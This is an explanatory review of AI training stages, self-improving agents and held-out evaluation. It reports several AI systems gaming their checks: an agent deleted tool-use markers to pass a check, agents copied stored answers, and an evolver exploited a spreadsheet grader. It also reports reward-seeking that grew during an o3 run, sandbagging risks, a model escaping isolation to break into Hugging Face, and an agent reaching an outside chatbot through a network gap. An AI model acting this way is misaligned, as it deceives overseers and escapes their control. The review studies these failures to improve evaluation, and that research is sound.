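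Suppose the known attempt has ten actions and the starting point moves back three at a time. The policy first takes over with one action left. Each time its estimated success rate reaches a threshold η, the starting point moves back, so the policy takes over with four actions left, then seven, then all ten. This reverse stage ends when the policy meets the threshold from the original start on most training tasks. In an illustration with η at 80%, the policy at checkpoint 60 could take over with about 60% of the steps left.

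The update relies on each new starting point being only a few actions away from one that the policy has already mastered. The policy tries several openings, then several completions from each distinct position that the openings reach. Suppose three of four completions succeed from one position and one of four from another, and equally many openings led to each. The average success rate is 0.5, so openings that led to the first position get an advantage of +0.25 and those that led to the second get −0.25. An opening can therefore earn credit for reaching a good position even if the completion that followed it failed. The method compares each completion only with others from the same position.

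A lucky pass at an intermediate stage should do limited harm to the final decision, because the last test covers the whole task. But a policy can pass every reverse test and still fail in situations that the known attempts don't cover. A forward stage addresses this by starting every run at the beginning of the task and letting the policy choose its own actions for a progressively longer opening portion.

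The system counts how many different positions each group of openings reaches, and lengthens the openings when the average count stops changing. A stable count could mean that the policy has explored what it can at that length, or that it has become repetitive, since a policy that always opens the same way also has a stable count.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Du and colleagues' method reached 90.1% on ALFWorld and 80.2% on WebShop. An earlier method that also moves the start back along successful attempts scored 83.0% and 61.0%, figures that Du and colleagues took from earlier publications. Because their method both adds the forward stage and changes how actions earn credit, the comparison supports the combination but provides little evidence about the threshold.

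### What the next stage inherits

Every stage updates the same weights, so a later stage can undo the gains from an earlier one. In Rufus-Air, the reasoning stage raised the GPQA score from 68.2% to 73.5%, but it fell to 67.9% after the coding stage. After the next stage, two measurements of the same checkpoint gave 71.1% and 73.4%, and the finished model scored 75.6%.

The benchmark has only 198 questions, and those two measurements show that noise alone can shift a score by more than two points. The score fell by 5.6 points, so some of the drop was probably real. If so, the skill recovered without another stage devoted to it. A team that tested only the finished model would have missed the drop.

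The coding-agent stage had the opposite result. The model's SWE-bench Verified score rose from 65.6% to 67.8% during the stage, but was back at 65.6% when training finished. The gain was 11 of 500 issues, about one standard error, so it may have been noise. The team did not run this benchmark after the search stage, so they can't tell which of the last two stages was responsible for any real drop.

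A stage can also make the policy's outputs less varied. During the coding stage, the success rate on a single attempt rose by 7.3 points, while the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by only 2.3 points. Most of the gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the policy could already sometimes solve. That reliability is useful in a finished product, but attempts that succeed or fail together give the next stage less to learn from, as Bailey and colleagues found when their Solver became too predictable. The policy's choices became more varied during the search stage, however, so a stage doesn't always reduce variety.

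Stylistic habits also carry over between stages. Responses had grown longer over fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without becoming correspondingly more useful, so the last stage used a length penalty. The team had seen one cause in a trial of the instruction-following stage, where grading each response on about ten criteria, including optional ones, led the policy to write long, repetitive answers that addressed as many criteria as possible.

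A later stage can also benefit from what the model learned in an earlier one. Instruction-following training produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model has to reason about complex instructions before it can satisfy them.

### Reward-seeking that grows during training

A policy can also inherit a tendency that ordinary scores don't reveal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. If the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking one both tell the truth. They behave differently only when they believe the grader rewards something their developers don't want.

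The researchers created that difference by training two copies of the same model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The researchers used training rather than putting the claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

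The models were checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. With about 300 attempts behind each figure, chance can't explain the growth.

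Another set of tests provides evidence that the later checkpoint was not simply better at absorbing documents. In these tests, the documents described preferences about coding style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Over the same run, models increasingly sided with the grader against other authorities. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little. A general improvement in absorbing documents should have increased both effects.

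The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and all the checkpoints come from a single run, so the experiment didn't measure what happens when training moves from one stage to the next. But a safety stage that started from the late checkpoint would inherit a model that is highly sensitive to its grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that safety training might only teach such a model what graders reward in the training settings, leaving the underlying tendency in place.

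Hacking in an earlier stage could make this worse. Training gpt-oss-120b, a separate open model, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking to spread. Its mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. A trick that fools one verifier helps only on tasks that use that verifier, so training across a hundred verifiers gives few chances to reinforce the trick. Working out what the grader rewards can help on all the tasks. The o3 results don't test this prediction, because they follow one run over time and don't compare narrow training with varied training.

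If the prediction is right, a sequence of stages with different rewards could strengthen reward-seeking even if each stage prevents its own hacks. Rufus-Air leaves the reward that is easiest to game until last to shorten the policy's exposure to it, but the policy would then train on that reward after most of its reinforcement learning, when its reward-seeking might be strongest. Repeating the document experiment on the checkpoints before and after each stage would show whether reward-seeking increases.

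### Safety reviews between stages

Frontier laboratories also place gates between larger phases of a model's development and deployment to check whether it is safe to continue. A model can pass one of these gates without having learned anything new. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves to the next phase only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

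During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff use the model, it has access to the internet, internal messages and source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily its behaviour can be monitored. It checks for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, the company runs more safety evaluations and reviews the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use. Outside experts also test the most capable models.

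These reviews leave more to judgement than a solve-rate threshold does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets in advance the performance levels that signal a possibly dangerous capability, but the final determination also reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company may approve continued development and internal use if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model that reaches Critical, the highest risk level, needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

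A model could pass a gate for dangerous capabilities, which requires a low score, by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating a measured capability as a minimum, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. A reward-seeking model can also pass an alignment test by behaving as it thinks the grader wants. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 recognised that a conflict between grader and user was a test and sided with the user.

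OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes a gate within training, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

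In August, OpenAI announced that safety concerns had led it to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest model intended for release and to hold back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two developments behind its growing concern: a July incident in which a research model escaped its isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

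In a second pause, from September 20 until October 1, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before staff stopped it. During the pause, OpenAI investigated and added two independent barriers to internet access.

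## What happens when an agent's upgrades, or its judge, are accepted automatically?

People make the final decision in safety reviews at frontier laboratories, but in many self-improving systems a program decides whether to accept each upgrade. In most of these upgrades, the agent edits the parts of the system around the model, such as its code, tools, prompts or skills, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Skills are files of written instructions that the agent opens when a task calls for them.

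*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides this outer loop into four steps. The system diagnoses a weakness, proposes a change, evaluates the proposal and builds accepted changes into its successor. The successor then starts the next round, so a change accepted by mistake can persist after the test that passed it is no longer used. The survey cites an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates. The self-modifying system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

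### A score that decides which agents have descendants

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible, so the Darwin version relies on benchmark scores.

The process starts with one coding agent built around a fixed language model. In each iteration, an agent from the archive studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent then attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the strongest agents then attempt another 140.

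Any new agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. Agents with higher scores are chosen as parents more often, although having many children lowers an agent's chance of being chosen again, and no agent's chance falls to zero. A lucky score therefore gives an agent extra descendants without eliminating its rivals. In a comparison version that always built on the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvement harder.

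After 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain the gap, but choosing the highest of many noisy scores also tends to produce an overestimate. Most of the improvement still seems real, because the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which played no part in its selection.

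In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same process to reduce fabricated tool use, where an agent claims to have run a tool, such as a test suite, but hasn't. Their check relied on markers of tool use in the agent's log. One variant of the agent removed the markers and passed the check without solving the problem. It could do this without access to the checking program because it could edit the code that produced the markers.

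### Hidden answers and a sound grader

Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026), in *EvoSkill v2*, protect more of the evaluation from manipulation. Their system has three agents. A benchmark adaptor turns the user's description of a benchmark into a fixed list of training, validation and test tasks. A solver attempts the tasks, and an evolver rewrites the solver's skills after each round.

The evolver works on a machine that holds only training material. It can read the solver's training attempts, their scores and, where the benchmark supplies them, the correct answers to the training tasks. The validation and test attempts, their scores and the grader's code never reach that machine. A separate agent, the adaptor, draws up the task list, because an evolver that did this itself could raise its score by moving difficult tasks out of the test.

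An earlier version of the system shows what this isolation can't prevent. Its goal was to maximise the score on SpreadsheetBench v2, in which an agent repairs or completes Excel workbooks. A workbook stores each formula along with the value from its last calculation. The grader compared these stored values with the expected ones without recalculating. The evolver responded with a skill under which the solver corrected the text of a formula but left its old stored value in place, with no recalculation.

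Huang and colleagues don't explain why the old values earned marks. One possible reason is that some of the benchmark's reference workbooks also contain values that differ from a fresh calculation. The researchers dropped tasks with such workbooks from the new experiments, and their new grader recalculates every formula.

Hiding the answers prevents an evolver from copying them, but the same grader usually marks the training and test tasks. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts work that leaves old values in place, and a solver fails 30 of 100 hidden tasks that it could pass this way. An evolver can learn the trick from the training tasks alone, and the hidden score will rise by 30 points, which would look like good generalisation. Only examining the grader, or using a second one without the same defect, would reveal the problem.

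EvoSkill v2 also has no advancement criterion for skills. It accepts the evolver's changes after every round, because a rule that keeps only changes that raise the score can reject good ones when scores are noisy. On the held-out spreadsheet tasks, the solver passed 81 of 312 attempts without skills and 126 with EvoSkill v2's skills. A rival method, SkillOpt, keeps a change only if it raises the validation score, and its skills led to 102 passes. But EvoSkill v2's evolver had more information about the correct answers. When both methods received only pass/fail results for the training attempts, the totals were 105 and 107. The methods differ in several other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring higher scores, but it does show that useful skills can accumulate without that requirement.

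### When the agent writes its own tests

An agent that writes its own acceptance tests can pass them without exploiting a flaw in someone else's grader. In their survey, Pu and colleagues note that self-written tests can reward behaviour that fails in deployment, citing experiments by Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*.

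In these experiments, a language model writes a program that plays an Atari game, along with tests for that program, and revises both for ten rounds. The researchers separately measure the program's real performance under game settings that the model never sees. In one such setting, the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of making the new one.

Seven models each worked on five games. In all 35 cases, the final score on the model's own tests was at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the final programs played worse than random moves. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that lost every point, scoring −21, which is only slightly worse than random play at −20.7. The other nine are clearer failures. Qwen3.6-Plus scored zero in three games despite scoring at least 0.92 on its own tests.

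The self-assigned scores were mostly high from the start and stayed high, rather than rising as real performance fell. In one run on Breakout, real performance went from 17.6 to 7.5, back up to 18.1 and down to 12.2, while the program kept passing nearly all of its tests. The agent found a good strategy twice and overwrote it both times. Some of the gap between test results and real performance comes from the design of the experiment, since a model can't write tests for game settings it doesn't know about.

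Guo and colleagues give a general limit on what such tests can do. A gate can reject a good change or accept a bad one. If it relies only on evidence the agent can see, then

(false rejection rate) + (false acceptance rate) ≥ 1 − d

where d is the largest difference in the probability of any visible result between good and bad changes. Suppose good changes pass the agent's tests 95% of the time and bad ones 90% of the time, and the gate sees nothing else. Then d is 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 95%. A gate that accepts whatever passes makes exactly that much error, with 5% false rejections and 90% false acceptances.

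Two rules meant to safeguard the tests helped little on Breakout. One allowed the agent only to strengthen its tests, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. For four of the six models compared, each rule gave a lower average score than no protection.

The researchers' remedy, SEAL, adds a hidden audit that runs the current and proposed programs on games the agent can't see. SEAL accepts the proposed program unless it does clearly worse, and tells the agent only whether it accepted the change. After a rejection, the system restores the previous program and its tests. SEAL gave a higher average than no protection for all six models, and showing the agent the audit scores after a rejection never gave a better average than hiding them.

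The audit accounts for only part of SEAL's benefit. In a smaller comparison with an equal number of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the old version after a rejection reached 13.9, so most of the benefit in that comparison came from being able to reject a change and undo it.

SEAL can also promote a worse program. In one run, an accepted change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. Small losses can also accumulate, because the audit tolerates them and compares each proposal with the current program rather than the best one so far. With a 5% tolerance, ten accepted changes that each lost the full 5% would together lose 40%.

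### A judge that has to win its place

Program tests can't check everything an agent might produce. A judge can grade a research paper or a proof, but if the judge never changes, an agent may learn to satisfy it completely. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which this happened. By the end, the fixed reviewer was accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

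Their system lets the judge improve but controls when it can change. The search for better agents runs in epochs, and one fixed judge grades all the agents' work within each epoch. Meanwhile, the system develops challengers to that judge and tests them on an anchor, a set of examples with known verdicts, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. The agents can't see the anchor examples that decide promotion. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current judge only if it beats that judge on the anchor.

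The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. For a judge with S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes the accuracies that are plausible given those results. A challenger with 8 correct verdicts out of 10 gets an estimate of 53%. An incumbent with 70 out of 100 gets 62%, so it keeps its place despite its lower raw score. This helps prevent a challenger from winning through a lucky run on a few examples, which is the same error that small samples cause at a success-rate threshold.

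When the judge is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, because verdicts from different judges aren't directly comparable. It keeps the results of program tests and regrades older agents only when the search returns to them.

In coding, the judge is a reviewer that reads each proposed patch and adds its verdict to the test results. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best coder from this search passed 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search without a co-evolving reviewer, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166. Both results favour the co-evolving reviewer, but either difference could be due to chance.

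It is also doubtful that the reviewer's verdicts produced the DeepSWE gain. The original reviewer's first six successors accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests. The seventh and last accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. By then the search had generated its best coder, under reviewers that accepted nearly everything. Iacob and colleagues found that 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the coder and the reviewer shared, so work on the reviewer may have improved the coder directly.

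Each of those lenient reviewers had beaten its predecessor on the anchor. A rule that requires a new judge to beat the current one can still install a poor judge if the current one is worse.

### What the anchor rests on

The paper-writing results are larger. Four automated reviewers each judged 100 papers from each writer.

| Reviewer | Papers accepted, fixed-judge search | Papers accepted, co-evolved search |
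|---|---|---|
| Sakana prompt | 1% | 5% |
| HyperAgents | 12% | 40% |
| Fixed-judge search's own reviewer | 64% | 86% |
| Co-evolved search's own reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The right-hand column shows the best writer from the whole run, which took about five times as much search as the fixed-judge writer. With a similar amount of search, the co-evolved search reached 38.8%. The advantage doesn't depend on the system's own reviewer, since without it the averages would be 26% and 44%. But one reviewer accepts 5% of the co-evolved writer's papers and another accepts 86% of the same papers, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are included. No human expert read the papers.

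The anchor for paper reviewing is a set of accept and reject decisions on human-written papers. It tests whether a reviewer agrees with those imperfect decisions, but not whether the reviewer can judge papers from a machine that has been learning to get reviewers' approval. The reviewer from the fixed-judge search accepted machine-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones.

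To correct this, the system collects the machine-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of the machine writers' papers, which Iacob and colleagues call equal stringency. But equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody measured that. The system also rewards rejecting every collected paper, whether or not it deserved rejection. The resulting reviewer agreed with human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-judge search.

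The proof-writing experiment is a small example of a judge favouring the agent it helped to select. With the co-evolved grader on a panel of three, the best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and a human-designed prover averaged 4.07. Without that grader, the co-evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08.

The coding anchors have a firmer basis because, on DeepSWE, the known verdicts come from running the benchmark's tests on real patches. The reviewer still inherits any defect in those tests, just as EvoSkill's evolver inherited the defect in its spreadsheet grader.

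### A judge with no anchor

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge change without testing it against outside verdicts. It trains a proposer (called the challenger), a solver and the judge that scores the solver's answers. The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly, and is penalized for repeated or badly formatted tasks. The judge begins as an existing reward model, so it already has some ability to score answers.

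After each round, the judge trains on pairs of answers. The system decides which answer is better from how the models produced it, and the judge's own scores play no part. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other, the solver answers a task in smaller parts, and the combined result counts as better than its answer in a single attempt. The judge's loss on each pair is

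−log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training on this loss widens the gap between the two scores.

This avoids the most obvious circularity, a judge learning from its own verdicts. But the labels are assumptions about which method usually gives the better answer, and some will be wrong. For example, if answers assembled from parts tend to be longer, the judge could learn to reward length. When Kwan and colleagues removed a length penalty in their experiments, the solver exploited that kind of reward. J-Zero has no gate that would reject a new judge with this fault.

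J-Zero nevertheless beat a comparable self-play method by an average of 4.2 points across eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points across three without them. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods declined after two. The judge doesn't mark the checkable benchmarks, so a drifting judge can't have inflated those scores. The scores are indirect evidence that the judge stayed useful, but they would not necessarily reveal a growing bias on open-ended tasks. J-Zero relies on the solver's later results to show that the judge's training worked, whereas the Red Queen system tests the judge itself before promoting it.

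### Skills that work with only one policy

Some systems change the skills and the model's weights together. The policy learns to use its collection of skills, called a skill bank, and the system keeps changes to the bank that help the policy. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, call this rule cooperative acceptance. In its ideal form, the system chooses

S_t = the bank S among the candidates that maximises J(θ_t, S)

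where θ_t is the policy at round t and J is its success rate. The rule never asks whether the skills would help another policy, or whether this policy could use other skills. Each side adapts to the other's habits, including the exact wording of the instructions.

So no other candidate can beat the chosen bank with that policy. This nearly restates the rule, and real systems search only a few candidates. It would take an experiment to show whether the policy also becomes more sensitive to changes in its skills.

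Feng and colleagues tested it on six combinations of four training methods and five benchmarks. They took policies from different points in training and gave each one the final skill bank, then altered versions of it. Some alterations changed the wording but kept the meaning, some removed necessary steps or added irrelevant ones, and some replaced the strategy with a wrong one. In five of the six combinations, at least one kind of alteration hurt policies from later in training significantly more than earlier ones.

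The CODA audit applies such alterations to a finished policy and its skill bank. The worst result was a success rate 5 to 13 percentage points below the rate with the original bank, a loss of 52% to 93% of what the skills had added. The altered skills still gave better results than no skills in every combination.

Those worst cases include deliberately wrong instructions, on which a policy that follows instructions should do badly. Taking the lowest of several noisy results also exaggerates the loss somewhat. The rewording test is more revealing. In one combination, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning cut the 50.3% success rate by 10.9 points.

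The original score was accurate for the policy and skills that were tested together. But skills are text, and after deployment people or other agents may rewrite them far more often than anyone retrains the model. The same caution applies to EvoSkill v2, which leaves the weights fixed but tested its skills only with the solver they were written for. A pipeline that accepts skill edits automatically would have to retest the policy and its skills together after each edit and whenever the model changes.

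## What makes a held-out evaluation fit to check a promotion?

Retesting an agent after every change is useful only if the test doesn't share the faults of the gate that accepted the change. Engineers often call the reference they test against the ground truth. Nobody has a perfect measure of a skill such as programming, so here the term means a reference that stays fixed during the run and that nothing in the training loop can influence.

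*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) defines an agent's true performance as its average score over all the tasks its developers care about, and treats an evaluation set as a sample of those tasks. It requires the sample to be independent of the development data, the initial system and any randomness in the process that proposes changes. A benchmark that engineers consulted while designing the training tasks may not be independent, even if none of its tasks appear in training.

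Fixed reference labels can still be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that improves prompts for contract review. A software bug had changed some "violation" labels to "compliant". When the agent correctly pointed out that a contract lacked required tax clauses, the system marked it wrong, and the optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The deletion would also have looked like an improvement on held-out cases with the same bug.

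*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a time limit can also make a gate miss losses. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks, but none within the gate's time limit, so it scores 0. With each update, it becomes fast enough on one task and loses the ability to solve two of the slow ones. After ten updates, its score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. Testing it on new tasks would not reveal the loss unless the time limit were also longer.

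### When the two scores disagree

If a policy improves on the gate's tasks but not on held-out ones, it may have learned to pass the gate without learning the skill. Wahi's system raises a warning whenever the training score rises in a round and the held-out score doesn't. A sound gate can produce the same pattern, so the warning is only a reason to investigate.

The held-out test may be too easy to show improvement. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent's new version scored 0.944 on the training tasks, compared with 0.927 for the old one, but both scored a perfect 1.000 on the held-out tasks. A test can also be too hard to show improvement, since a policy that has just learned to sort five numbers may still fail every list of fifty.

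Forgetting can lower the held-out score while the trained skill improves. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions in a grid world. Its BabyAI score rose from 67.0 to 88.8, but its score in WebShop, the simulated shop, fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

Sometimes the fault is in the grading software. One of Wahi's prompt changes led an agent to return its findings as a list, and the scoring program crashed on correct answers because it was written for a different structure.

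A useful next step is to test the policy on new problems from the training environment with a verifier that doesn't share the gate's suspected flaw. If the score rises there, the policy has probably learned the skill, and the held-out test measures something else. If it doesn't, the gate is more likely at fault. Running the previous checkpoint on the held-out tasks helps identify forgetting, because a policy that has forgotten a skill will fail tasks that its previous checkpoint passes.

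### How far the test should be from training

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) distinguishes unseen tasks in a training environment from unseen environments, which may differ in their states, actions and dynamics. For promotion checks, it helps to split unseen environments into new settings for familiar work, such as the 50 environments RLVE held out, and new kinds of work.

Xi and colleagues found large differences between these levels. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. They also trained the model on one environment at a time and tested it on all five, which involve quite different tasks.

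| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by search) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The last average hides the 18-point loss on WebShop, while scores in the other three environments rose by 1.8 points on average. A mixed average similarly hid the collapse in self-play with a leaking gate.

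Transfer is sometimes much better. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's action. Reinforcement learning on terminal commands alone raised the terminal score by 14.2 points, the software engineering score by 11.5, the search score by 11.8 and the tool server score by 5.0. The gains in the other domains appeared within ten training steps, so they may partly reflect learning what kind of prediction earns reward.

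A held-out evaluation should test what the promotion implies about the policy. Moving a policy to the next difficulty level implies only that it has mastered the current one, which new problems from the same environment can check. Using a policy to replace a general-purpose agent implies much more, so the evaluation should include new kinds of work.

### What unseen problems can miss

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, a study in the *Findings* of the ACL conference, asked how much an ordinary split between training and test problems reveals. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another directly on its test set, then gave both the test. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

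(accuracy of the test-trained copy − accuracy of the training-set copy) / accuracy of the test-trained copy

With reinforcement learning, the gap was almost zero. The table gives test accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
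| DeepScaler (competition mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

The gap stayed below 2% with a smaller model, another model family, DAPO and three further question sets. When the models learned by imitating worked solutions instead, the gap ranged from about 5% to 36%. However, the 7-billion-parameter model that imitated test solutions scored no higher than the untrained model on three of the four benchmarks, so it is a poor basis for comparison.

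Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen problems are no longer enough to test generalisation. The near-zero gap would also appear if reinforcement learning generalised well to similar problems. It still shows that a gain on such a test is little evidence that the policy can handle different problems.

They therefore ran three harder diagnostics. First, they trained five copies of the model, each on one difficulty level of MATH. The copies' averages across all levels differed by only 1.5 points, but on the hardest level, the copy trained on that level scored 64.0%, while the other four averaged 54.9%. That copy had already practised the problems it was tested on. In a related experiment, a copy trained on the hardest level beat the untrained model by only 2.5 points on new problems from that level. A 3-billion-parameter model did the opposite, gaining 3 points on practised problems and 25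 on new ones. Judging by the percentages, each level probably had only 40 new problems, too few to settle how well training on hard problems transfers.

For the second diagnostic, the researchers trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80, ordered by how much their wording differed in meaning from the training set. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain fell from 7.25 points in the closest group to −2.5 in the farthest, and the smaller model's fell from 2.25 to −3.75. A loss of 2.5 points is only two problems, so the steady decline in both models is better evidence than the final losses.

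The last diagnostic changed a rule, such as by telling the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on altered ones, and in the published examples it still applied the usual rule. Human reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of altered problems solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop. But the comparison didn't include the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

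### Access to tasks, grading and results

A held-out score can rise along with the training score and still be wrong if the agent can access the answers. In early runs of Wahi's system, agents found stored results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in one set, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' access to tools. One case revealed the cheating because it mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do.

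Knowing the grading rules can be enough to inflate a score. Another optimiser noticed that a judge favoured certain keywords and told the agent to put them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Testing the agent on new contracts would not have exposed this if the same judge had graded them.

The model writing the edits also shouldn't see results for individual held-out cases, because it can write a rule for a case it knows failed. Wahi's system therefore lets only a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, control the evaluations. The agents that diagnose failures and write edits see only training cases. The orchestrator reads only the pass rate on the held-out cases, not the individual failures.

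### How much can 19 cases show?

Wahi's largest experiment had 100 cases, 81 for training and 19 held out. After optimisation, the training score rose by 11.1 points, a net gain of nine cases, and the held-out score rose by 10.5 points, a net gain of two. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars, based on the normal distribution, are too narrow for small tests. If an agent passes all 19 cases, they even shrink to zero. The paper recommends Bayesian or Wilson intervals. For s passes in n cases, with p = s/n, the 95% Wilson interval is

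[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 19 passes out of 19, it runs from 83% to 100%. The next table uses scores close to 74%.

| Cases passed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 41–93% |
| 14 of 19 | 51–88% |
| 74 of 100 | 65–82% |
| 740 of 1,000 | 71–77% |

Comparing the same cases before and after a change gives a more precise estimate of the gain. Suppose two failing cases now pass, raising the score from 12 to 14, and no other result changes. A paired version of the Wilson interval puts the true gain between about −7 and +27 percentage points. If two results changed at random, both would improve one time in four.

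The similarity of the gains is weak evidence because a score on 19 cases changes in steps of 5.3 points, and the closest it could come to a gain of 11.1 points is two cases, or 10.5 points. Still, repeating an unchanged evaluation usually changed Wahi's results by at most one case, so the edit probably did help on some of these 19. How much it would help on other contracts is much less certain.

Most of Wahi's other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and Wahi calls their scores "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement". The system's written rules cap held-out sets at eight cases, and there is no explanation for why the 19-case split exceeds that cap. The held-out score never blocks an edit by itself, because the system keeps an edit if it passes the earlier checks and the training score doesn't fall.

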